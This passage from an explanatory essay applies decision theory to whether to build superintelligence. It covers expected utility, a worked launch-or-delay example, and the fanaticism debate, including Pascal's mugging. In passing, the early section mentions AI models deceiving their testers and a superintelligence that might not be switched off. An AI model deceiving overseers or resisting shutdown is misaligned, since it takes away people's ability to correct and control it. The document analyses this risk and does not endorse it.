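# Decision-making when AI outcomes span utopia and extinction

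## The choice, the claims and the standard decision rule

Decisions about superintelligence are choices under uncertainty, with possible results ranging from utopia to human extinction. Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. Utopia means a future far better than the present, with great wealth, good health and long lives. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Decision theory, a field in philosophy and economics, supplies rules for choosing when the result is uncertain. The rules mostly agree on everyday choices but can conflict on superintelligence, so that a government following one rule would permit a launch that another rule forbids.

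The options are to build and deploy superintelligence now, later or never. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls this "the Oppenheimer Question" in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). AI speeds up growth enormously if nothing goes wrong, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone. The question is whether to develop it, and at what level of risk to stop.

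In practice, a few firms make the choice first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI among the handful that dominate the training of leading models in the United States. Governments can license, delay or forbid what those firms do. Jones makes the economist's objection that the laboratories "do not internalize the risks to all of us", because their owners collect the profits from a launch while most of the possible loss falls on other people. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Even a founder who is willing to gamble her own fortune needs a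 rule that she could defend to the other people involved when the decision risks eight billion lives.

Most technologies became safe through failure. When aircraft crashed, investigators found out why and engineers changed the design. That method needs survivors and repeated attempts, and a launch of superintelligence may offer neither. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a launch carries less than a 1% chance of disaster, engineers would need about 300 launches in a row without one. There have been no launches so far, and the first disaster could prevent any more. Smaller failures do help, since a weaker model that deceives its testers is a warning about stronger ones. But people can switch off the weaker model and perhaps could not switch off a superintelligence. How much the evidence carries over is therefore a matter of judgement, because only the launch itself would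 settle the question.

Waiting is different because whoever waits can still launch next year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a related result, a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and the adopters do not bear all of them. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how good the promised benefits are, since people forgo them in the meantime.

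### Claimed benefits and the record so far

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could pack a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, help to cure most diseases and lengthen human life. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports growth figures of 10 to 15% a year from Amodei and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, along with a suggestion from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that people should plan for whole economies doubling. Wynne and Derr's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, estimates that US output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870. Incomes double in under 40 years at that pace, whereas at 10% a year they rise more than fiftyfold in the same time, according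 to a calculation by Jones reported by SIEPR.

The case for such growth is that AI could speed up the discovery of ideas. Long-run growth comes largely from people finding better ways to make things, and the supply of good researchers limits how fast they find them. A program that does research removes this limit, since anyone with enough computers can run a million copies of it. For the extreme case where machines do all the research, Jones writes the flow of new ideas as K × A^φ, where K is the stock of capital (computers included), A is the stock of ideas, and φ measures how much old ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is above zero, growth can explode because more ideas raise output, more output buys more machines, and more machines find more ideas.

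His slides also include the objection. Many tasks in an economy complement one another, so the slowest essential task holds back the rest. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet each automated a great deal of work, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. AI may merely be the next invention needed to keep it there, a view Jones calls pessimistic but possible.

Little economic benefit from AI has shown up in the data by late 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate the effects of the data-centre boom. Spending on the centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of US output, or about $840 billion a year, but it has raised GDP by only about 0.3% because American firms import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying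 stock market boom brings the figure to 0.6%. These estimates cover the effects of construction and of shareholders feeling richer, but not what the AI itself produces, which is the benefit that a defender of launching has in mind. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that AI has had small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. In July, Furman put AI's total contribution to productivity since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He expected productivity growth to settle near 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

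This counts against the large claims less than it might seem, because the economy of 2026 contains no superintelligence and past general-purpose technologies took decades to change output. Carollo and colleagues themselves think large and lasting effects are likely. They cite the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as evidence that AI already speeds up research. The record does rule out the argument that the growth has already started and a launch would merely continue it.

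Forecasters asked about much stronger AI mostly predict growth between the historical record and the claims. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts and people with a proven record of accurate forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. In one scenario, AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s under this scenario was 3.5% a year, and the AI experts' was 5.3%. Even the growth rate that AI experts thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded had a median of 9.3%. The scenario stops short of superintelligence as defined above, so these forecasts may understate growth after a successful launch.

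O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared published futures that range from modest growth to human extinction. They attribute most of the gap to capability, because AI researchers expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task and most economists' models do not include them. But respondents to a survey by Karger and colleagues disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. The survey is the better evidence on this point because it described the same capabilities to everyone before asking about growth. Its results also mean that better economic models alone may not settle the dispute.

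Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do include double-digit growth in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's own institute. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They say the scenarios are not predictions, attach no probabilities to them and leave catastrophic risk out of the model. The 15% figure depends on the scenario's assumptions, so nobody can use it in a decision without first judging how likely those assumptions are.

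Cures take longer to judge. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given full approval to no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A decision on the nearest candidate, zasocitinib, is due in early 2027, though there is a dispute over whether it counts as an AI drug. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, the small first trials that test safety, but that the advantage might not last into the later phases, where most drugs fail. The tracker gives the FDA's rough pass rates: about 70 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 go on to phase 2, and only six or seven get through phase 3. Since a drug can take 15 years to develop, the lack of approvals in 2026 is weak evidence either way about cures in 2040.

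Estimates of extinction risk are no better supported. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so these estimates rest on arguments about how one would behave and on experiments with weaker systems. Experts' figures differ enormously. Wynne and Derr drew both limitless abundance and human extinction on one chart of living standards, but saw little empirical evidence for either.

### Expected utility

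A decision maker can still assign probabilities to all this if probability means degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who gives a launch a 10% chance of causing extinction expects extinction as strongly as she would expect to draw the only black ball from an urn of ten. She can't base this number on a record of past launches, but her degrees of belief must still be consistent (the chances of all the possible results add up to 100%), and she should update them when she gets new evidence.

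Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. To find an option's expected utility, multiply each outcome's utility by the chance of that outcome and add up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A common defence of this rule doesn't apply to a launch that happens once, because it relies on results over the long run. For example, an insurer that takes thousands of small bets at favourable odds will almost certainly come out ahead.

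In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument that doesn't depend on repeating the gamble. It starts from four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. First, she can compare any two of them, even if only to call them equally good. Second, her preferences do not run in a circle; if they did, she would pay a little for each swap and end up poorer with the gamble she started from. Third, if she prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one (continuity). Fourth, if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both are combined with the same chance of the same third outcome (independence).

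Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets the four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted sum. Her preferences determine these numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

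The theorem is valid, so anyone who rejects the rule must reject at least one of its conditions. Continuity implies that a small enough nonzero chance of extinction is worth accepting for a chance of utopia, so a person who would accept no such risk rejects continuity. Independence draws more objections. Someone might refuse a 1% risk of extinction for a chance of utopia when the world is otherwise safe, yet accept the same trade if an asteroid already had a 90% chance of ending everything first. Both options have the same outcome if the asteroid hits, so that possibility should not affect the choice between them. Switching therefore violates independence, but many careful people still feel inclined to do it.

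Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument takes the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later extended it to degrees of belief, but he didn't think it applied to every decision. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish three conditions. Under risk, a person knows what could happen and how likely each result is, as at a roulette table. Under ambiguity, she knows what could happen but not the probabilities, although she could in principle learn them, as with an urn holding an unknown mix of red and black balls. Under the third, which Benk and Sokol call uncertainty but "ignorance" describes better, she cannot even list the possible results. Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory in that third condition.

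A 10% chance of extinction from launching superintelligence is a rough estimate, unlike the known odds in roulette, and any list of outcomes surely omits futures that nobody has imagined. On Savage's view, expected utility applies to the problem as written down, but the theory cannot be used to settle whether that description resembles the world. Defenders of the rule reply that a government which declines to write down numbers still has to permit the launch or stop it, and that either decision makes sense only on some view of the odds. The reply has force, but it shows only that choosing is unavoidable, not that any one set of numbers deserves trust.

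### The worked choice

To compare the rules, suppose extinction is worth 0, the present world 1 and utopia 10, and the decision maker has three options.

Launch means deploying superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of extinction. Delay means doing ten years of safety work, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe (also counted as 0) during that time, and then launching with a 5% chance of extinction. If humanity survives either launch, it has a one-in-three chance of reaching utopia. Otherwise the technology disappoints and the world is much like the present one. Never means keeping the present world for certain, which is an idealisation because a world without superintelligence still has wars and pandemics, and a rival may launch anyway.

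| Option | Extinction or catastrophe (0) | Present world (1) | Utopia (10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Delay | 5.95% | 62.7% | 31.35% | 3.76 |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The table can be checked quickly from the average utility of survival, which is 4 (one chance in three of 10 and two in three of 1). Launch gives a 90% chance of survival, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Delay requires surviving both the wait and the launch, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 0.95 × 4 ≈ 3.76. Expected utility therefore ranks Delay first, Launch close behind and Never a distant third.

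All of these numbers are illustrative, and the 10 is the most questionable. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, it means that the decision maker is indifferent between keeping the present world for sure and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of utopia and a 90% chance of extinction. It doesn't mean that utopia is ten times as rich. Many people would refuse that gamble. Someone who would gamble only if the chance of utopia were at least 50% values utopia at no more than 2.

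How much risk the rule will accept depends on that value. Call the worth of utopia u and the extinction risk of an immediate launch p. Survival is then worth (u + 2)/3 on average, and Launch beats Never when

(1 − p) × (u + 2)/3 > 1

Solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p < (u − 1)/(u + 2)

For u = 10 the ceiling is 9/12, or 75%. An expected-utility maximiser with these values would launch at any extinction risk below that rather than give up superintelligence for good. The ceiling is 25% at u = 2 and about 97% at u = 100. At the example's 10% risk, Launch beats Never if utopia is worth more than about 1.33. To prefer Never, a person would have to turn down even a gamble with a 75% chance of utopia and a 25% chance of extinction.

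The extinction risk and the value of utopia may be linked, although the formula treats them as separate. Jones suspects, in the SIEPR article, that if AI is capable enough to transform growth, it is also capable enough to be dangerous. If so, evidence that AI is stronger than expected would raise the chances of both utopia and extinction, and lower the 60% chance of an outcome in between.

The choice between Launch and Delay, by contrast, depends only on the odds of survival, because survival is worth the same after either launch and u cancels out. If q is the extinction risk after ten years of safety work, Delay wins when 0.99 × (1 − q) is more than 0.90, so q must be below about 9.1%. The work has to cut the original 10% risk by roughly one percentage point to make up for the danger of the wait itself. A believer who values utopia at a million and a sceptic who values it at 2 should therefore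 agree on whether to wait, if they accept the same odds and neither minds getting utopia ten years late.

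## A tiny chance of an enormous future: the problem of fanaticism

The more valuable utopia would be, the more extinction risk an expected-utility maximiser will accept rather than forgo superintelligence permanently. Expected-utility maximisation does not itself limit that value. If the value can be arbitrarily large, then any chance of reaching utopia, however small, can justify giving up the present world. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough good.

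*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) illustrates the problem with a simpler case, in which a donor must choose between two charities for her $2,000. One gives out bednets in countries with malaria and would certainly save one life with the money. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could support happy minds indefinitely. The donor thinks there is a minute chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that her $2,000 would bring this about.

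Wilkinson's example involves infinitely many lives, but a large enough finite number gives the same result. Expected value theory applies the expected-utility formula to lives saved, or some other count of the good, rather than to numbers derived from the donor's preferences among gambles. A one in 10^100 chance of 10^101 lives comes to ten expected lives, compared with one for the bednets. The theory therefore favors positronium, even though the donor will almost certainly let someone die and achieve nothing in return.

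### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the best-known example of fanaticism in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun.

The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow, then ten times, then 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes he can pay. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can grant any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise he made. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer's expected value is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over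 the wallet.

On one view, Pascal's mistake was to assign the same probability to promises of every size. If his confidence had kept falling as fast as the offer grew, as it did when the offer was money, no offer could have persuaded him. This answers the mugger, but it helps less with positronium, because the number of lives at stake there depends on physics rather than a stranger's word, and nobody has shown that probabilities in physics must shrink as fast as the stakes grow.

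People's dislike of such bets may also be a poor guide. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a riskless one, and others in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, accepts the warning about biases but still argues for a theory that rejects fanaticism. The experiments concern risks that people wrongly ignore, so little follows from them about a chance of one in 10^100. A more useful question is what else a person must give up to reject fanaticism.

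### The devil's deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that a decision-maker must give up at least one plausible principle. In the paper's example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Every swap looks worth taking, so she accepts them all. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket would give her a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is below one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

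Expected value favours every swap, since each one makes the expected number of years almost ten times larger. But the general proof does not assume expected value:

1. Start with any sure payoff and choose a target probability, however small.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight cut in its probability.
3. Then there is a chain of deals, each better than the one before and each slightly less likely to pay. With cuts of 0.1%, the chain gets from certainty to below one in a million in 13,809 steps.
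4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity). So the last deal in the chain is better than the first, and a tiny chance of a vast payoff beats the sure thing.

Every theory must be at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory accepts the argument's conclusion that, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better. Recklessness is therefore the same as fanaticism. A timid theory rejects step 2, because it holds that for some payoff, no increase in its size can compensate for some arbitrarily small cut in its probability. A non-transitive theory rejects step 4.

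Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a person give bad outcomes extra weight, is also reckless unless utility has an upper limit.

### The price of each escape

Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity aside, but it has the usual problem of preferences that run in a circle. The woman would pay the devil a small fee to swap her last ticket for her first, and he could then take her through the same trades and charge her again.

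Recklessness causes trouble with gambles that have no largest prize. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, and an expected-value maximiser prefers the game to any prize it can pay. If she may play one of two identical games, then whatever she wins, she would rather hand back the prize and play the other, though she had no reason to prefer it at the start. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game for every reckless theory. They also show that, on weak further assumptions, reckless theories imply that any chance of an infinite reward is better than every finite reward.

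Kosonen (2022) adds in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms for expected utility imply a ceiling on utility. For example, a game worth more than every finite prize violates the continuity axiom. Any chance of playing it, however small, is better than a moderate sure prize, so no gamble between the game and a smaller prize is exactly as good as the moderate one.

Timidity causes problems even at ordinary probabilities. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, this might be no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. A redesign gives the machine a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which looks like a clear improvement. A second redesign raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous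 number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who rates this final machine no better than the first has to say which redesign was not an improvement.

A ceiling on value leads to odd choices near the ceiling as well. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin that gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second coin gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years already come close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery can count for more than all the extra years. The same theory can also favor long shots. In a utopia whose history books describe an excellent past, it may recommend a policy that helps only a few people, and only if a conspiracy has faked those books, over a policy that helps everyone alive. This is because, if the books are accurate, the world is already so close to the ceiling that further benefits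 hardly count.

Wilkinson poses a related dilemma for opponents of fanaticism. He thinks someone choosing between saving one life for sure and a 90% chance of saving two should choose the same way between saving 1,000 for sure and a 90% chance of saving 2,000, because each identical life adds the same amount of good. Opponents who reject this let the scale of a decision change its answer, while those who accept it end up preferring a trivial good to an astronomical one because the trivial good is very slightly more probable. Letting scale matter seems tolerable when the stakes include the whole species. A government can reasonably gamble with one budget in a way it would not gamble with everything, since losing a budget leaves people who can recover. But Wilkinson can answer that the value of each outcome should already include such consequences.

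### Lives in a distant galaxy

The most discussed argument for fanaticism relies on places that nobody can affect. Suppose a donor can back either a small project with a 0.1% chance of creating 1,000 happy lives or a large one with a 10% chance of creating a trillion. The large project is plainly better. Suppose also that, whatever the donor does, a distant galaxy contains 1,000 happy lives of its own in exactly the cases where the large project would succeed.

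| | 10% of cases | 0.1% of cases | 89.9% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy alone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Galaxy plus small project | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Galaxy plus large project | 1 trillion + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Counting everyone, the small project gives a 10.1% chance of 1,000 lives and the large one gives a 10% chance of over a trillion. A timid theory must sometimes refuse to accept a slightly lower probability in exchange for a hugely larger payoff. So for some numbers like these, it implies that the donor should think the large project no better, purely because of a galaxy she can't reach. Wilkinson sets his own version in ancient Egypt, after an old objection in population ethics that the happiness of the ancient Egyptians should not affect whether a couple today has a child.

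The argument relies on separability, the principle that events elsewhere that a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) shows that separability leads to a contradiction when combined with stochastic dominance. Few decision theorists dispute stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of good, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

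Let W be the St Petersburg game played for happy lives, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller, which makes the prizes 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is better than both X and Y by stochastic dominance. Separability then implies that playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. But Russell links X and Y with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice W's prize minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap prizes. Each lottery keeps its stated probabilities, and X and Y together always give twice W's prize. So two copies of W are better than two copies of W, which is impossible.

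The case above has only three possibilities, so this does not show that the donor's choice there should depend on distant galaxies. A fanatic can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the argument then works without contradiction. Russell objects that the reason for believing the restricted principle (distant events are none of the donor's business) supports the unrestricted one equally well, and the unrestricted one is false if only the number of lives matters. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that the original argument is unsound but maintains that a more careful version can justify its premises. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences do not run in circles, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better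 or worse. The last is the easiest for an opponent of fanaticism to deny, because it cannot hold if value has a ceiling that some outcome reaches.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Most people would instinctively treat a chance of one in 10 quadrillion as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has revived it. The approach needs a cut-off, and there is no natural place for one. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, Pascal can keep his wallet, but a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any sure good. Taking that bet is hardly less fanatical than taking one at exactly one in 100,000.

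The simplest version also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is far above the cut-off if it is described as one outcome. But ten happy years could go in millions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, and a person who ignored all of them would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ordering the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. Their rule no longer depends on the description, but it makes the cut-off more important than anything else. A chance of 10^80 lives that falls a trillionth of a percent below the cut-off is no better than a chance of a single life just above it.

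A more practical problem is that small risks add up when they are repeated. Suppose a laboratory ignores risks below one in a million and runs experiments that each carry a one-in-two-million chance of human extinction. It would ignore the risk every time, yet over a million experiments the chance of extinction would be about 39%. The laboratory can avoid this by judging the whole series as one decision, but then it needs a rule for which decisions to group together. A year of its own experiments may be safe enough even if a decade of experiments at all laboratories is not.

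Anyone who discounts small probabilities can also be led through a sequence of trades that drains their money, a difficulty Kosonen considers especially hard to answer. Suppose a charity uses the one-in-a-million cut-off and prefers a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a million people to saving ten for sure. Now suppose both plans can work only if another event happens first, and that event has a one-in-10,000 chance. The chance of saving a million falls to one in 10 million, which the charity ignores, so it pays a fee to switch to the plan that saves ten. If the first event then happens, the chance of saving a million returns to one in 1,000, and the charity pays a second fee to switch back to the plan it started with.

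Defenders of expected value cannot simply appeal to the long run, because average results tend to approach expected value only when the number of bets is large compared with the odds against winning. Kosonen imagines a Satan who returns every 50 years and offers to toss a biased coin. Heads brings an immense number of happy planets, and tails brings 50 years of torture for everyone on Earth. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the chance of ever seeing heads is negligible. Accepting each offer maximises expected value because the prize is so large, but accepting them all almost certainly produces a billion years of torture.

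### Uncertainty about everything else

Another proposal counts every probability, however small, but places fewer requirements on the decision maker. According to Russell, Tarsney has defended stochastic dominance as the only requirement on choices under risk. If the donor considers only the lives her donation might save, neither option dominates, because bednets give a better chance of saving at least one life and positronium gives a better chance of saving a billion. But one option may dominate once she includes all the good and bad in the rest of the universe, about which she is deeply uncertain.

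Saving one life for sure brings the universe up to any given total amount of good only if everything else falls short of that total by one life or less. The long shot, if it pays off, can make up a huge range of shortfalls. When the donor is uncertain enough about everything else, a shortfall of one life or less is so improbable that the long shot has the better chance of reaching every total, and therefore dominates.

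Wilkinson gives a condition for this, using a bell-like curve with heavy tails called the Cauchy distribution. Its width (the distance either side of the middle that contains half of the probability) must be at least v/ε, where v is the sure good and ε is the chance that the long shot succeeds. If the sure good is one life and the width is a million lives, dominance favours a large enough prize at chances down to roughly one in a million. Below that, dominance doesn't rank the options, and the donor may choose either. This kind of cut-off is less arbitrary than choosing a number because it depends on the donor's own uncertainty, but someone still has to judge how wide that uncertainty is. The proposal also permits fanatical bets without requiring them, which Russell calls a "half-hearted" rejection of fanaticism.

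Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to argue for fanaticism. Suppose the donor rejects fanaticism and is uncertain about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which historians know little about. While she remains uncertain, dominance makes the long shot better. Yet she can predict that if archaeologists told her what happened there, whatever it was, she would no longer think the long shot was better. Wilkinson finds this absurd, because the donor could skip the research and adopt the judgement she knows she would reach.

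Russell replies that the fanatic does the same thing. Given two separate games of the St Petersburg kind, the one with slightly larger prizes is better by dominance. But once the fanatic learns which prize that game gave, she would rather have the other game, still unplayed, and she can predict this too. The principle behind Wilkinson's complaint therefore counts against fanaticism as well. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, which seems the right degree of confidence given these arguments.

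### When there is no expected value

The Cauchy distribution also has no expected value. The good and bad tails are both so heavy that each adds up to infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no definite answer. So a donor with these beliefs about the universe can't calculate the expected total for either charity.

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek built a simple example in 2004, the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, as in the St Petersburg game, but gains alternate with losses. Heads on the first toss wins 2, on the second loses 2, on the third wins 8/3, on the fourth loses 4, and so on, with ever larger amounts at ever smaller probabilities. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

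1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms have a sum that approaches about 0.69. Repeatedly adding one gain and then two losses gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Since the gamble doesn't put its outcomes in an order, it has no definite average value.

Heavy tails can also make an expectation infinite in one direction. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem, which he applied to climate change. He assumed that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. He also assumed that scarce data leave a heavy tail, in which the probability of more extreme outcomes shrinks too slowly to offset that rise in value. The expected benefit of moving a little consumption from the present to the future is then infinite, so a standard cost-benefit calculation implies that people should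 give up almost everything now. Weitzman's remedy was to limit how bad the worst case can be in the calculation, but the recommended policy then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

The worked choice avoids these problems because it has only three outcomes, each with a finite value. A fuller description of superintelligence might include utopias of unlimited size and futures worse than extinction, with unlimited suffering. If both tails were heavy enough, the expected utilities of Launch and Delay would be undefined. An analyst could get an answer by truncating the tails, but the choice of where to cut them may determine that answer.

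### Superintelligence without a ceiling on value

Solving the earlier break-even condition for u, the worth of utopia, shows that Launch beats Never at an extinction risk of p when

u > 3/(1 − p) − 2

For a launch to be acceptable at a 99% risk of extinction, utopia must be worth more than 298. At 99.9% it must be worth more than 2,998, and at 99.9999% just under three million. If the value of utopia, u, has no upper limit, any risk short of certainty is acceptable when utopia is valuable enough. Ignoring small probabilities, such as those below one in 100,000, would not rule out a launch at 99% risk, because the chance of utopia would still be one in 300.

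A value of 298 is small compared with the numbers people reach when they count future lives. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, uses an estimate of ten quadrillion people who could still live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, over a million times as many as are alive today. Such numbers are a strong reason to avoid extinction but a much weaker reason to prefer Launch to Never, because most of those people could also live in a world without superintelligence. Counting them raises the value of both utopia and the present world's future, and u measures only the ratio between the two. That ratio becomes enormous only if most of the value depends on superintelligence, for instance because people could never settle other star systems without it.

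In the choice between Launch and Delay, large stakes magnify any difference in the chance of utopia. That chance is 30% for Launch and 31.35% for Delay. At u = 298, the expected utility is 90 for Launch and about 94 for Delay. At u = 3,000,000, Delay is ahead by about 40,500.

A small change to the example reverses this. Suppose the decade of safety work also brings rules that make the technology slightly less useful, so that a surviving world reaches utopia 31.8% of the time rather than 33.3%. Delay's overall chance of utopia falls to 29.9%, a tenth of a percentage point below Launch's. With utopia worth 10, Delay still wins by 3.63 to 3.6. Once utopia is worth more than about 45, Launch wins, even though its extinction risk is 10% and Delay's is 5.95%. Following the rule then means accepting four extra percentage points of extinction risk for a tenth of a point more chance of utopia. Someone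 who wants to hurry therefore has to show that speed makes utopia more likely, because utopia's value alone can just as well be a reason to wait.

### Large risks and small contributions

People who work on AI safety often object that a 10% risk is nothing like the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, compares work on such causes to voting in an election, which few people would consider a case of Pascal's mugging. But a large risk does not mean that any one person can do much to reduce it. One of Russell's examples of a real choice of this kind is using money that could prevent thousands of malaria cases to reduce the risk from AI very slightly.

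In Balfour's dialogue, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that buying one more pint would pay the electricity bill of the brewery that is developing the vaccine. The descendant gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. Buying the £2 pint therefore has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives, which is ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but this only lowers the expected number to a tenth of a life, which is still good value for £2.

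Voting differs from this because small contributions add up. If ten thousand donors each lowered extinction risk by one in a million, together they would lower it by a percentage point, and that reduction would be lost if each donor followed a rule of ignoring her own effect. But no number of extra pints would make the stranger's story likely. So the comparison with voting supports donating if the donor has good evidence that the combined effort works, even when her own share is tiny.

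She also needs to know that her contribution would help and not do harm. A grant for safety research might train engineers who then help to build dangerous systems sooner. She can't learn this from experience when the probabilities are so small, since it would take about three million trials without a disaster to establish that a risk is below one in a million. If she sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, a tiny difference between her guesses about the chances of helping and of harming decides what she should do. Balfour's mugger applies the same reasoning to choosing a grocery shop, since one route might carry a slightly higher chance of colliding with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated such probabilities would let them determine its actions, instead of dismissing them as people do.

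Governments and leading laboratories are in a different position, because moving from Launch to Delay lowers the risk of catastrophe in the worked choice by about four percentage points. Even a laboratory with a one-in-ten chance of holding back its rivals as well would lower the risk by about 0.4 points, which is far from Pascalian. These actors can also badly overestimate the benefit of waiting and still be right to delay, because Delay remains the better choice until its risk reaches about 9.1%, nearly double the assumed 5%.

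## Growth against extinction: Charles Jones's model and bounded utility

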